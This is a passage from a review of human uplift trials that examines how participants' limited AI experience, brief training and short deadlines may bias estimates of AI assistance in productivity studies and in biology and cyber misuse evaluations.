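| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from +19% to −18% is a little over two standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so it is probably not all due to chance. But it can't be attributed to practice. Besides having more experience with AI, the returning developers had better models by then, and many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code. The ten who came back may also have differed from the six who didn't.

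The gap between returning and new developers also does not show that practice helps, because METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, and the gap is only about as large as its standard error.

METR considers even the basic estimates unreliable because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers than before refused to join a study that would make them do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

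Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is three hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

This kind of selection may also have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended work, where AI might have helped more. If others did the same, part of the 19% slowdown came from the choice of tasks.

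Some developers in the second trial also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, tries to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speedup of 20%, compared with about 6% overall in METR's data. The post uses values chosen to favour a high speedup, so 20% isn't a best guess.

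An uplift trial that recruited experienced AI users could have the same selection problem. The people who benefit most from a model have the most reason to refuse a place in the control arm, so those who accept may be the ones who benefit least.

### What training can change

Training could make people better at asking a model for help, better at judging its answers, or more willing to rely on it. These can change independently, so someone may write excellent prompts and still accept a wrong answer. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of AI training in knowledge work, uses the term "AI interaction competence" for the skills and habits of effective use, including filtering and checking a model's output.

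A ten-minute lesson can improve people's performance with a language model, seemingly mainly by getting more of them to use it. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam on spotting legal issues without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with optional access after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points (roughly a third of a letter grade) higher than untrained students with access (p = 0.027). Access without training did not improve scores.

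Chen and Bao estimate how much of the gain came from more students using the model and how much from better use by students who would have used it anyway. By their best estimates, wider use contributed more, but the confidence intervals are wide. Wider use seems unlikely to explain the whole gain. If the lesson had helped only the extra 15% of students who used the model because of it, each of them would have had to gain 1.8 grade points (0.27 ÷ 0.15), or nearly two letter grades. Spread over everyone in the trained group who used the model, the gain would be a more believable 0.66 points each. Either the lesson also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or the estimated gain is too high by chance.

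*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports the best-known experiment with a training arm, which took place at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short instructional materials that gave an overview of prompting. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks that suited the model. The other half worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that a straightforward prompt would lead to the wrong recommendation.

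| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 only | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: coherence out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Business case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 alone raised consultants' scores by 1.3 points, and adding the overview raised them by another 0.18, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.014). Nearly everyone with access used the model, so the overview probably improved how they used it, by helping them write better prompts or making them readier to accept its answers. When design experts regraded the same work, the difference was similar but less certain (p = 0.07).

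*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction also improved students' learning-oriented prompting in a randomized trial in a university programming course. Students took the follow-up test about six weeks later on paper, without AI, so it couldn't measure how well they worked with a model by then.

### When training did not help

On the business case, consultants who received the overview were correct about 11 percentage points less often than those who had only GPT-4. The 95% interval runs from roughly −22 to +1, so the difference could be chance. But the consultants with the overview finished sooner, and graders who didn't know the right answer found their recommendations somewhat more coherent. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the poor results in the AI groups to over-reliance. The overview seems to have increased that reliance without improving judgement.

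More reliance can help or hurt depending on how good people's own answers are. Suppose someone submits the model's answer on a share *r* of tasks and their own answer on the rest. If *p* is the model's accuracy and *q* is the person's, their average score is:

r × p + (1 − r) × q

Raising *r* improves the score if the model is more accurate than the person and lowers it if the person is more accurate. In the business case, consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time. If GPT-4's answer was always wrong, the results imply that untrained users relied on it about 16% of the time and trained users about 29%. The biology novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were rarely right on their own, which helps explain why those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

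Training people in a rigid method can also make their results worse. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested two forms of instruction on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had access to Microsoft Copilot. In the first task, pairs had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan. Half of the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. The pairs given this protocol produced fewer documents, and of lower quality.

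The protocol had little chance to affect skill because most people in that group didn't carry it out. Of the 165 whom the researchers classified, 77 couldn't connect with their partner, and only 37 used Copilot together as instructed.

For the second task, employees in the same group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and practised refining their prompts over several turns, while the comparison group learned about Copilot's features and basic prompting. The "thought partner" training was associated with higher quality, but only among the best documents. Because the training combined a change in attitude with guided practice, the effect of willingness to rely on the tool can't be separated from that of prompting skill. More serious weaknesses are that one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, only 210 individual documents were available for analysis, and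 the AI model that graded them was sensitive to their length.

Guidance has also had mixed effects on what people learn about a subject. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates new to construction engineering reviewed material with AI or with lecture slides alone. On a later test without AI, students who had used AI with a framework for writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides group, compared with 0.09 for those who had used AI without the framework. But the paper also summarizes a trial by Franco and colleagues in which neither guided nor unrestricted access to AI improved scores on an exam taken without it. Students with AI in that trial also attempted fewer practice questions.

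### How far the results apply to misuse

Office work resembles a planning trial more than a laboratory trial, since both produce a written document. On the shoe tasks, the overview increased the benefit of GPT-4 by about 13%. If similar training had increased the benefit in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial by the same proportion, the assisted score would have risen from 63% to about 68%, just short of the 70% needed to reach Anthropic's limit. This is only an illustration, since the participants may already have had some training, and the shoe tasks were much easier for a model than a weapons plan.

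The law students' results can't be applied in the same way, because AI access without training brought no benefit that could be multiplied. The two studies don't provide a common factor for adjusting an uplift trial's results to account for participants' lack of training.

Willingness to use the model should be considered separately. A volunteer given access to a model might not use it, while an attacker who has decided to use AI needs no persuading. If participants in the assisted arm of an uplift trial behave like the untrained law students, their average result will greatly understate the benefit to such an attacker. Ten minutes of instruction, or a requirement to consult the model, might remove much of this problem without long practice.

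Good judgement about AI answers is harder to teach to someone new to the field. The consultants were skilled and working in their own field, and many still accepted a wrong answer. A beginner in biology would be even less likely to notice one, and lessons in prompting don't teach the biology they lack.

Domain novices may gain more from access to AI itself than the experts in METR's trial did. In the consulting study, participants who had done worse on a first task without AI improved most when they got GPT-4. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues found in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (2026) that AI can also narrow the performance gap between people with more and less education. The gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the tool had made up for skills that participants lacked, but they had not learned those skills by using it.

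*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* summarizes a ten-session trial in which 69 children and teenagers learned to program. Participants with an AI coding tool did 1.67 standard deviations better than the others while they could use it, but no better on an immediate test without it. This lack of improvement in unaided skill would matter little to someone attacking a computer, who could keep using the model throughout, but it would matter more in a laboratory.

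Better models may also reduce the value of prompting skill. The participant who wrote about METR's first trial found that later models needed much less guidance, and RAND's agents solved its cyber challenges with simple prompts. If so, lessons designed for older chatbots would overstate how much practice helps with newer ones, at least for work on a computer.

These experiments gave brief training, and none followed people through months of regular practice. A longer test, *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026), is planned at a global bank. According to its registration, it will run until June 2027 and examine whether targeted training helps workers use AI to perform better.

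*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* assigns some less experienced AI users to receive guidance and others to have more time. Biology and cyber uplift trials could also include both kinds of group, along with a control group that gets the same extra time. Comparing the groups would show how much of a low result came from inexperience with AI and how much from the deadline.

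## Records of how users' gains change over months

Unlike the training experiments, records from employers and AI companies cover months of ordinary use, but nobody randomly assigned users to longer or shorter use. Some of these records contain only users' opinions. For example, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers who consistently felt that AI made them more productive. METR's developers felt the same while AI was slowing them down, so measured output is better evidence.

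### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large US software firm. The firm introduced a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that read each chat with a customer and suggested replies. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

Workers got access to the tool after a three-hour online training session. Only two people ran the sessions and the firm had a limited budget, so workers on the same team started at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. This let the researchers compare each worker's change in output with that of colleagues who didn't have the tool yet.

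Before they had access to the tool, workers resolved an average of 1.97 problems per hour. The tool added 0.30, a gain of 15.2%. Most of the gain came in the first month, and it grew slightly in the second month and then stayed level until the end of the data. The size of the gain is less certain, because managers chose who got access first. The gain was 0.55 problems per hour when the comparison used the date a worker's team first got the tool instead of the date the worker did.

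Less experienced workers benefited most. People with less than a month in the job gained about 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year gained nothing. The lowest-performing fifth of workers improved by 36%, and the highest-performing fifth did not improve significantly.

New workers started at about 1.8 resolutions per hour. Those who had the AI tool from the beginning reached 2.5 after two months and more than 3 after five, while those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports about 3.2 after ten months for workers with the tool and about 2.6 for those without it, so most of the improvement with the tool had happened by month five. Because these figures combine learning the job with learning the tool, they don't show that people were still getting better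 at using AI. Workers without AI kept improving for months, and a control arm might do the same in a long trial.

The early levelling-off may reflect how little skill the tool required. Suggestions appeared unprompted, so the learning delay *L* in the earlier worked example would be close to zero. Participants in an uplift trial, by contrast, usually have to decide what to ask.

Monthly averages can also hide a delay of several days before users start to gain. Suppose workers gained nothing from the tool for their first three working days and 15% from then on. Their average gain would be 12.9% in a first month of 21 working days and 15% in the second month. That would look much like the pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, but a three-day trial would have measured no gain.

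Workers' habits kept changing after the average gain had levelled off. The third of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month followed less than 20% of them. By month five, that rate had risen by more than half. The workers who followed suggestions most closely at the start had the largest gains, but the average gain did not visibly increase when workers later followed more suggestions.

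Occasional outages let the researchers test whether workers had learned anything from the tool. During outages, workers who had used it still finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they first got access. This gain was small after one month with the tool and larger after three. It appeared among workers who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

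Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, and the chats during outages may have differed from other chats. If the result is right, months of using an AI tool can teach people both the subject and how to use the tool. A domain novice in a trial lasting a few hours has little time to benefit this way.

### Software developers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for the team to review and add to the product.

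Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase includes the effects of everything that changed at the company. To estimate the part due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used Cursor or Claude Code, with developers whose AI use had not changed as the control group.

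| Time since first using AI | Pull requests, compared with before |
|---|---|
| At adoption | 1.12 times |
| Three months | 1.51 times |
| Six months | 1.55 times |
| Nine months | 1.99 times |

Output rose by about 3% between months three and six, then by 28% between months six and nine. The gain had not levelled off when the data ended, and it didn't follow the usual learning curve, in which people improve quickly and then more slowly.

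The first figure in the table comes from a stricter analysis, which removes any change that affected all developers in the same calendar month. The later figures adjust only for the announcement of the target. Under the stricter analysis, developers' output at April 2026 levels of AI use was 1.46 times their output before adoption. He and colleagues treat this as their main estimate.

Two other methods, which compare AI users only with people who hadn't yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18% over the whole period after adoption. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level. According to He and colleagues, these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Even so, the estimated gain depends heavily on the method.

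### Longer-standing users of Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index report on learning curves (2026) used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Conversations with the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, according to Claude's own assessment.

The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow type of task, and was about 4 points when it also adjusted for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country. Longer-standing users were more likely to refine their work with Claude over several turns, which might help explain their success.

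Anthropic calls these results consistent with learning by doing. But it didn't follow anyone for six months, so the results don't show how individual users improved. They also can't show when improvement slowed, because the success comparison puts everyone into two groups. Time since sign-up is also a rough measure of practice, since a new user may have used ChatGPT for years and someone who joined a year ago may have used Claude only a few times.

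### Other explanations for the gains

Users' results can improve over several months even if their skill with AI does not. The table shows how well each record can rule out four other explanations for such improvement.

| Other explanation | Support workers | Developers | Claude users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models improved | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Weaker users left | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Users chose easier tasks | Yes | Partly | Partly |
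| Managers changed targets | Mostly | Partly | No |

**Better models.** Support workers who got access later started with a more recently updated version of the tool, but their first-month gains were similar to those of earlier users. Anthropic measured all its users in the same week and accounted for which model they used, so newer models can't explain the difference between its two groups.

Better models are a much more serious problem for the developer study. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, and the company's records don't show which model each developer used. The researchers tried to estimate the effect of each release. The first two appeared to reduce output, and the third appeared to raise it by 85%. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, it appeared to have an effect as large as some of the real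 ones. They concluded that they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of accumulated use.

The nine-month figure is especially hard to interpret. The records of AI use began in February 2025, so no developer could reach nine months before November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Much of the large increase between months six and nine may therefore have come from better models.

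Records of whole user populations also make it hard to tell whether individual users improved with experience. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that task completion rose over time among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. But the mix of tasks changed over the same period, and the models or the people using them may have changed too.

People who get little from an AI tool are more likely to stop using it, which can raise the average success rate even if nobody improves. Suppose half of new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in 55%, for an average of 65%. If half of the weaker group leaves within six months and everyone else stays, the average rises to 68.3%. This gap of about 3 points, which involves no learning, is close to what Anthropic found after comparing similar tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't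 rule out this explanation, or that early adopters were more skilled from the start.

The developer study is better protected against this problem. Among the 246 developers who were active throughout, average output rose even more, to 2.3 times its earlier level. But the nine-month estimate can only include people who started using AI by July 2025, and those who started later might have improved less.

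Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared workers with their own earlier results, though the later months include only those who stayed in the job. Quitting is more likely to distort the comparison of new workers with and without the tool, because fewer of those with the tool quit. If the workers who would have quit without it were weaker than average, they would have made the tool look less helpful than it was.

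Workers at the support firm couldn't improve their results by picking easier customers, because the firm assigned chats to whoever was available. The developers had more choice over their tasks, but they didn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall.

A shift by developers towards newer projects could have raised the average gain without anyone getting better at using AI. AI adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically non-significant 12% in older ones.

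Anthropic compared similar tasks, which reduces this problem but can't remove it, because two conversations of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. However, people who had used Claude for longer generally brought it more advanced work, so easier tasks don't obviously explain their success.

Users' tasks can change so much within a few months that early and late success rates don't measure performance on the same kind of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated market value of the average session rose by 27%.

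Support workers earned bonuses for meeting performance targets. If the firm had changed those targets for everyone, the change would have affected workers with and without the tool, so comparing the two groups would largely remove its effect. The comparison wouldn't remove the effect of a target that managers set only for workers with the tool.

The developers' company had publicly set a target for the same measure of output that He and colleagues used. Output rose by only about 10% when the company announced the target, and developers who never used AI faced it too. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the total gain. But some developers may have responded to the target by both starting to use AI and changing how they worked, and the study can't separate the effect of those other changes from the effect of AI. Anthropic's data don't include targets set by users' employers.

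Output can also rise for reasons nobody has identified, so a comparison group is essential. *Evolving with AI* (2026), an analysis of developers' activity logs, found that typing increased both among people who used AI and among those who didn't, though faster among AI users. Without the non-users, the whole increase among AI users might have looked like an effect of AI.

### More use or more skill?

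Even if AI caused all of a gain, users may have gained more because they gave it more work, not because they had become better at using it. At the company He and colleagues studied, average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months.

He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of experience by counting how many lines of AI-written code each developer had accumulated. In their stricter analysis, each doubling of that total was associated with about 1.7% more pull requests. But productive developers accumulate lines faster, so some of the association may reflect higher output leading to more AI use. The company also began reviewing most code automatically, which may have helped it handle more pull requests without developers becoming more skilled.

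Heavier use is associated with higher output over short periods too. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. They estimated that, adjusting for time spent working, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it. This compares weeks with different amounts of use, so it doesn't show whether an hour with Copilot became more valuable with practice.

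Some evidence suggests that people stop experimenting with prompts quite early. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chatbot logs, found that users kept bringing new kinds of requests but settled on two to four ways of phrasing them after a few sessions. Their early conversations were also strongly associated with whether they kept using the chatbot. People who use a chatbot for months may therefore not keep getting better at prompting, though their usual phrasing could already work well and they can improve in other ways, such as by checking answers.

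### What this means for a short trial

These records can't show how much of a gain would appear in a trial lasting only a few hours. The support study measures the gain by month, and Anthropic divides users at six months. METR's developer trial covers some of the earlier period, but Becker and colleagues found its evidence on learning unclear.

These records are more useful for judging a trial of several weeks. An eight-week trial of a tool like the one in the support study would probably capture nearly all of the average gain. A trial of the same length at the software company could have missed a large later increase, whether that came from practice, heavier use or better models. The measured gain did not shrink over the following months in either workplace, which is some reason to worry more that a short trial's result is too low than that it is too high. That reason is weaker for misuse,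 where people without AI might catch up by a different amount.

A correction factor, a number by which to multiply a short trial's result to estimate the gain for practised users, would depend almost entirely on which curve was used to calculate it. The support workers' gain barely changed after the first month, which gives a factor close to 1. The developers' gain grew from 12% to 46% in the stricter analysis, which gives a factor of nearly 4. Using the nine-month figure of 99% instead would make the factor about 8. A trial that found a gain of 5 percentage points could then imply a long-term gain of 5, 19 or 41 points.

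The workplace records and the misuse trials measure different outcomes, so a better estimate of the workplace curves wouldn't solve the problem. Support workers and developers could already do their jobs without AI, and the records show how much faster they worked with it. In the hardest misuse trials, most participants never finish the task. Faster work on familiar tasks can't show how many of them would succeed with more practice, especially if they lack laboratory skills or don't understand the subject.

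## Evaluators' interviews, forecasts and design standards

Many people who run uplift trials think that inexperienced participants can make a model look less useful than it is. This view is based on professional judgement rather than measurement, and it comes from a small group. Luca Righetti, for example, was a senior author on the eight-week laboratory trial, wrote METR's post about it, and is corresponding author on the STREAM reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. Agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

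### What interviewees said about skill with AI

For an appendix to STREAM, published in August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed several people who had run uplift studies. A number of them said that the assisted arm's results depend heavily on how good participants are with AI tools. Many had seen participants use the AI less than researchers expected. Some had also seen participants rely on the AI and forget that they could search the web. Both habits lower the assisted arm's score, but training that only encourages people to use the model more would correct the underuse and worsen the overreliance.

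Most interviewees thought participants should have training or previous experience with AI when a trial is meant to find the most a model could contribute. If researchers instead want to know what ordinary beginners can do with a model today, untrained beginners are the right participants.

The choice of model and interface also affects the result. Participants with several models can use one to check another, but a developer assessing a single model then can't tell how much of the gain came from that model. Participants use a tool more if it is easy and pleasant, so McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to test any custom interface before the trial. They also suggest that laboratory participants might benefit from showing a model live video. The volunteers at Los Alamos had something similar but went back to text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*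 attributes part of the trouble to an interface less polished than those of public chatbots.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose five things about the assisted arm: what AI training participants received, how much AI experience they already had, which models they could use, whether safeguards were on, and whether they had extra tools. They cover the time limit under a separate heading, as a limitation that developers should point out, because a study lasting days may produce very different results from one lasting weeks or months.

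All of this guidance is preliminary. STREAM's 28 scored criteria apply to benchmarks, so a developer could meet all of them without reporting whether the participants in its human trial had ever used a chatbot. The guidance has had little visible effect on this point in Anthropic's later system cards.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people, only one of whom worked at an AI company. That interviewee said of recruiting someone who has never used generative AI, "I think you will not see much uplift", but added that the same participant might succeed after six months of learning. The closest test of this prediction, the cell-culture analysis in the laboratory trial, weakly suggested the opposite, with more experienced users gaining less.

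Another interviewee said that if a trial is repeated six months later, people will be more used to language models, so a higher result could come from more skilled users instead of a better model. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Only 16 of the 53 people approached agreed to take part, and two of the paper's co-authors also worked on the laboratory trial.

### The 2026 guidelines

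*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls skill with AI and knowledge of the subject the "strongest expected moderators" of AI's effect, the traits most likely to make it larger or smaller. Little evidence from misuse trials supports this expectation for AI skill. For trials with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend sorting participants by both traits and randomizing within each group, so that neither arm gets more of the skilled users by chance.

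The guidelines also include a partial correction for participants who barely use the model. Alongside the main intention-to-treat analysis, researchers can estimate the effect on people who use the model when they have access to it. In the simplest case, they divide the average effect by the share of the assisted arm who used it. If access raised success by 6 percentage points and 60% of the assisted arm used the model, the effect on users would be 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 percentage points. This assumes that access had no effect on the other 40% and that nobody in the control arm used AI. It doesn't correct for people who use the model badly.

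The guidelines set no minimum study length. They list short studies as a threat to validity and give the example of a one-hour coding experiment, which can't show whether people later develop new skills or come to depend on the tool. They also warn that people may improve because they have seen the test before, which researchers could mistake for growing skill with AI.

Following the guidelines in full would take far larger trials than the field usually runs. For new claims about AI's effects, they set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A trial would then need about 170 people in each arm, instead of about 100, to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Testing whether skilled users gain more than unskilled ones would take roughly four times as many people, or about 1,300 in total, if the difference in gains is also 0.4 standard deviations.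 That is more than ten times the size of the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed.

The stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes a trial more likely to miss a real danger, which was also the objection to OpenAI's correction for multiple tests. Equivalence testing, another of the guidelines' suggestions, is more useful for safety decisions. Researchers state beforehand the largest gain they would consider harmless, and conclude that the gain is small only if the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. A small, imprecise trial can't pass merely by finding no significant effect. The guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research.

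### What the forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the laboratory trial's results with predictions from subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute learned of the trial from Active Site in August 2025, while it was under way, but the forecasters made their predictions before seeing the results. The table shows the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks alongside the trial team's planning assumptions.

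| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Median forecasts | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about the assisted arm. They predicted a 27% success rate, but four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. Their forecast for the control arm may have been right, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with about 3% to 14%. The trial counts against a gain of 15 points, but it doesn't exclude the risk ratio implied by the forecasts.

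Poor elicitation is only one possible explanation for the 15-point shortfall. The 27% forecast depended on judgments about how hard the tasks were, how good the models' advice would be, how well beginners would draw it out, and whether they could carry it out by hand. An error in any of these could explain the miss. The trial team overestimated both arms by even more, despite having run pilots, so misjudging the difficulty of the tasks probably played a part. Forecasts could provide evidence about elicitation if forecasters predicted results separately for beginners and practised AI users, and a trial then included both groups.

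The forecasting error shows that informed people could not reliably predict how much beginners would gain in a laboratory. Expert opinion about how much those beginners would gain from another six months of practice deserves the same caution.

After respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk from biology fell within a much narrower range. According to Righetti, several people lowered their estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Such trials can therefore affect beliefs about risk well outside the laboratory. If a trial's participants got too little out of the models, forecasters who don't allow for that will converge on an estimate that is too low.

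### Which way the trials err

In METR's post, Righetti says nobody yet knows whether uplift trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. A trial measures the combination of what a model can do and what participants can get out of it, and he thinks many participants may be slow to learn. He explains in more detail why trials might underestimate effects than why they might overestimate them, and wants future studies to investigate which is the case.

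He also maintains that the result suggests a lower risk from mid-2025 models than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. The two views are compatible, because a trial can underestimate an effect and still be good evidence that the true effect is smaller than people had feared, as long as the error is smaller than the gap between the measured effect and the feared one. Active Site lists the compressed timeframe, the difficulty of the tasks and participants' inexperience in the laboratory as likely reasons for the low success rates. All three lowered success in both arms, so they don't by themselves imply that the trial underestimated the difference between the arms.

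Other features could have inflated the trial's results. A real attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention, whereas Hong and colleagues supplied both. The virus participants tried to make is also generally considered simpler to build than influenza. These advantages helped both arms, so they inflate the success rates without necessarily widening the difference between the arms. Disabling the models' safety classifiers could help only the assisted arm. The rules against email, messaging and posting on forums may also have favoured that arm, because people without a chatbot have more need to ask others for help. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects.

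### Are novices the right participants?

Some critics argue that trials should concentrate on people who already have scientific training, because they can make better use of a model's answers and so will benefit before beginners do. By the time a trial detects a gain among novices, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Past attacks give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that pursued biological and chemical weapons, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

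The reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one American in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people in the general population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 people with biology doctorates. AI would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's to cause as many extra successes among experts as among novices. If it raised an expert's chance by 10 points, novices would account for more of the added danger if their own chance rose by 0.007 points.

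No trial could detect a gain that small, so a null result among novices can't settle the dispute. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do harm, and that their attacks would do no more damage. The two historical cases cast doubt on both assumptions. The critics' point about timing still holds, because even if novices eventually pose the greater danger, a trial with experts could give an earlier warning.

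Skill with AI plays little part in either argument. Someone with a biology degree and a year of daily practice with language models may be a more plausible near-term threat than a complete beginner or a professor who rarely uses them. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

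### Remedies and their costs

Trial designers have proposed several ways to deal with inexperience and short deadlines. The table lists examples of published studies that used each one, at least in part.

| Remedy | Examples of its use |
|---|---|
| Training before the trial | OpenAI's 2024 study (a short session); Hong and colleagues (four hours) |
| Practised AI users | RAND's "black" team in 2024; Anthropic's teams for Mythos 5 |
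| Groups split by AI skill | Hong and colleagues and Tang and colleagues compared people by self-reported experience |
| Repeated measurement | Zhang and colleagues (a new answer every 30 minutes) |
| Bonuses for success | *ChatBench* (a small payment for each correct answer) |
| Reporting the best performers | Anthropic's catastrophic-scenario trial of Mythos Preview |
| Same people with and without AI | Meta's 2024 cyber study; ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants |

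**Longer training** costs money for every participant in both arms. A 40-hour course for the laboratory trial's 153 people would have added 6,120 hours, about a quarter of the maximum session time. The content is also hard to choose. If participants practise on laboratory problems, the control arm learns some biology from the course, which could shrink the difference between the arms. If they practise on unrelated problems, the skill may not carry over to laboratory work. Training only the assisted arm would avoid teaching the control arm biology but could inflate the difference.

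Recruiting experienced AI users saves training time, but they may also be more technically skilled than the attackers a trial is meant to represent. They might find it harder to work without AI, and those in the control arm might be more tempted to use it secretly. In the laboratory trial, only four of the 76 control participants reported using AI tools for help, in no more than a quarter of sessions, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Daily users might be less compliant.

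**Splitting groups by AI skill** requires a good measure of that skill before the trial starts. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session, after randomization. If the ratings of AI experience came from those surveys, assisted participants had already spent up to 16 hours with the models, which may have changed how they rated themselves. This is another reason not to rely on the finding that experienced users gained less. A short practical test before randomization would probably work better than a questionnaire. The main drawback of splitting the groups is that comparing them requires a much larger sample.

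**Repeated measurement** is the most direct way to see whether people improve with practice, but it needs several equally difficult tasks and an unchanging model. In the laboratory trial, participants received GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, according to Active Site, so any late improvement could have come from the new models. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name had not changed. Researchers can ask a developer to keep one version available, but it will be out of date by the end of a long trial. A longer trial also gives the control arm more opportunities to break the rules.

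One interviewee suggested that companies could provide a cheaper record of learning over months by releasing a tool to some users before others. The customer-support study used a staggered release of this kind. This approach suits legitimate work but would be hard to apply to dangerous tasks.

**Bonuses** may bring volunteers' persistence closer to an attacker's, but may also tempt them more to cheat. Because bonuses would motivate participants in both arms, they could raise both success rates without changing the difference between them. They could even help the control arm more, if those using the chatbot already find it encouraging.

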